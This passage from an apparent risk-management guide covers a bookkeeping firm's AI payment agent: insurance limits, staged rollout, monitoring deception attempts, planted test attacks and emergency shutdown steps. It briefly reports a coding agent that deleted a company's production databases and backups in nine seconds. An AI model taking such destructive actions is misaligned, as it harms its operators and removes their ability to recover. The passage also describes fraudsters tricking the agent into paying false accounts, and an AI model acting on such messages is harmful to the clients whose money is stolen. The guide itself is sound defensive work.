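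An insurance policy that covers deception may still not cover losses from a deceived agent, because such policies commonly refer to an employee who relied on a fraudulent message in good faith. The D&O Diary notes that some policies also require proof that the company checked changes to suppliers' bank details, so payment could depend on the company's records of its telephone calls.

Insurance may cover the worst scenario least, because some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy pays if someone deceives the agent, and how much it pays if the same trick affects many clients. The answer affects the payment limits. Assuming, for example, that the insurer would pay at most £100,000 and the firm has £50,000 in reserve, the combined limit on unchecked payments to unfamiliar accounts should fall from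 £250,000 to £150,000.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The firm can limit early losses by releasing the agent gradually. In the first month, the agent prepares payments but cannot send them, and the firm compares its work with the clerks'. The agent then pays bills for 20 clients who have agreed to take part and could survive a loss. The bank's limit of £5,000 per client caps theft through unfamiliar accounts at £100,000. If the controls work, the firm uses the agent for 100 clients and then for all 400.

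A small trial is good for finding ordinary faults, such as duplicate payments, genuine bills that the agent refuses, or clerks who skip the telephone check, but it is a poor test of resistance to thieves. At 600 attempts a year across 400 clients, 20 clients would attract only seven or eight attempts in three months. Even the original agent, without the payee list, would have a 98.5% chance of avoiding theft in that time. A patient thief might also wait until the agent controls more money. The firm should therefore base each extension on attack tests and working controls rather than on the absence of theft.

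### Monitoring that gives a warning in time

Loss counts remain a poor guide after full release. With the payee list, the firm expects 0.12 thefts a year. If thefts occur independently, the chance of a year without one is

e^(−0.12) = 89%

If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be

e^(−1.2) = 30%

The firm would need seven and a half years without a theft to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below its limit of 0.4 a year. The model, the tools and the criminals would have changed long before then. A theft would be stronger evidence, because the chance of at least one in a year is 11% at the expected rate and 70% at the higher rate, but a client would already have lost £50,000.

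Events that come before a theft are more common than thefts, so they give an earlier warning. The table assumes that staff and filters detect half of all attempts and that the payee list stops 90% of the payments a fooled agent tries to make to thieves.

| Yearly count | As the firm assumes | If attacks are ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 600 | 6,000 |
| Attempts that the firm detects | 300 | 3,000 |
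| Fraudulent payments that the list blocks | 1.08 | 10.8 |
| Thefts | 0.12 | 1.2 |

Blocked payments are a particularly useful check on the firm's assumptions. If those assumptions are right, the chance of blocking five or more fraudulent payments in a year is about 0.5%, but if attacks are ten times as common as assumed, it is 98%. Someone has to examine each blocked payment, because many will be genuine bills from new suppliers. The count would also leave out payments to thieves who had found a way round the list.

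The firm should suspend the agent if attempts reach a rate of 2,000 a year, the point at which expected losses reach the limit. It sees only the attempts that it detects, so it has to set the alarm lower. To find out how much lower, it can plant harmless trial attacks among the real email. Suppose it plants 100 and detects 50. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 40%, so 2,000 attempts might produce only

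2,000 × 0.4 = 800 detected attempts a year, or about 15 a week

The firm would normally detect about six attempts a week. If they arrived independently, 15 or more in a week would happen by chance about once in twenty years. Criminals often send messages in batches, so false alarms will be more common, but each should take only a few days of clerical work. A more serious problem is that the firm can plant only the tricks it knows about. Its detection rate for unfamiliar tricks is probably lower, which is a reason to suspend the agent early when the count is rising.

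The trigger of 2,000 also assumes that attackers do not become more skilful. Campos and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with the level of control that it requires. For this firm, the two are linked by

attempts a year × success rate ≤ 0.4

If the success rate doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%, the trigger would have to fall to 1,000 attempts. No affordable test can measure rates this low, but the firm can run the same attacks every quarter on a copy of the agent with its filters off. If twice as many attacks succeed as before, halving the trigger is a reasonable precaution. Testers should also add new attacks each time.

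Planted attacks can also show whether the controls still work. Each morning, software could try to send £1 to an account that the firm owns but has left off the payee list. If the payment goes through, the firm learns that the list has failed within one working day, the time stated in its safety case. Once a month, a tester could send a false change of bank details for a dummy supplier, to check that an employee makes the telephone call.

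Monitoring is too slow to prevent every loss. Infosecurity Magazine describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the production databases of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. No attacker was involved. Only limits that apply before the agent acts can prevent a loss that fast.

### What reopens or ends the approval

The firm should choose its triggers before launch, while nobody has a reason to explain a warning away.

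| Event | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 15 or more detected attempts in a week | Suspends payments and investigates |
| A theft, or a control that fails its daily check | Suspends payments and investigates |
| A new model version | Treats the approval as lapsed until the new version passes the tests |
| A new tool or source of data | Leaves it disconnected until it has listed and tested the new harm scenarios |
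| A published attack on similar agents | Tries the attack on its copy within two working days, while a person releases payments |
| A cheaper or better measure | Recalculates the ratio of cost to benefit |
| A change in the insurance policy | Checks that it could still refund the largest loss |

New model versions will probably be the most frequent reason to retest. Anthropic's last update came after ten weeks, and at that pace a firm that always used the latest model would retest about five times a year. It may be cheaper to stay on one version for as long as the supplier offers it. The firm should also check every day which model it is using, in case the supplier changes it without notice.

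Refusing a measure can stop being justified when a cheaper one becomes available, even if the risk has not changed. The firm refused to have a person approve every payment because this would cost £250,000 a year and prevent £4,800 of losses. At a disproportion factor of 10, it would have to adopt an equally effective check once one was available for £48,000 a year. Recording that figure makes the next review much quicker.

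Any employee should be able to suspend the agent without asking permission, because a needless suspension does far less harm than a theft. Only the partner should be able to restart it, after hearing from the adviser.

### Withdrawing an agent that others depend on

Stopping the agent can also cause harm, because suppliers and clients' employees still expect to be paid. Without a safer way to make these payments, the firm will be tempted to keep the agent running even when the risk is intolerable, so it needs an alternative ready. Its 20,000 payments a year come to about 80 each working day. If a clerk takes six minutes per payment (an assumption), that is eight hours' work, or one full-time job. To keep staff able to do this, the firm should practise working without the agent at least one day each quarter.

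In an emergency, the order of the steps matters.

1. Cancel the agent's power to pay bills, send email and edit records. The bank and the software providers should do this, since an instruction to the agent may not work if an attacker has manipulated it.
2. Hold all the payments that the agent has prepared. A clerk then makes the urgent ones, starting with wages, after checking the account numbers against a copy of the supplier file from before the suspected attack.
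3. Save the logs before anyone resets or updates the system.
4. Compare every supplier's bank details with the older copy, in case the agent has already saved a false account number.
5. Tell the bank, the insurer and the affected clients what has happened and which payments will be late.

The third and fourth steps need records that the agent cannot alter. PocketOS lost its backups along with its databases, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The bookkeeping firm should keep its logs and a daily copy of the supplier file where the agent has no access.

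A planned withdrawal can be slower. If the approval is due to expire and the partner does not expect to renew it, the firm can move clients back to clerks in groups, starting with those who could least afford a loss. The firm also needs a list of any software that uses the agent's output, such as a client's cash-flow forecast, so that none of those connections fails unnoticed. In the meantime, the agent can keep preparing payments for a person to release, unless the firm is withdrawing it because of a suspected leak. Once the last client has moved, the firm should cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, because an attacker could still use them after everyone has forgotten the agent.
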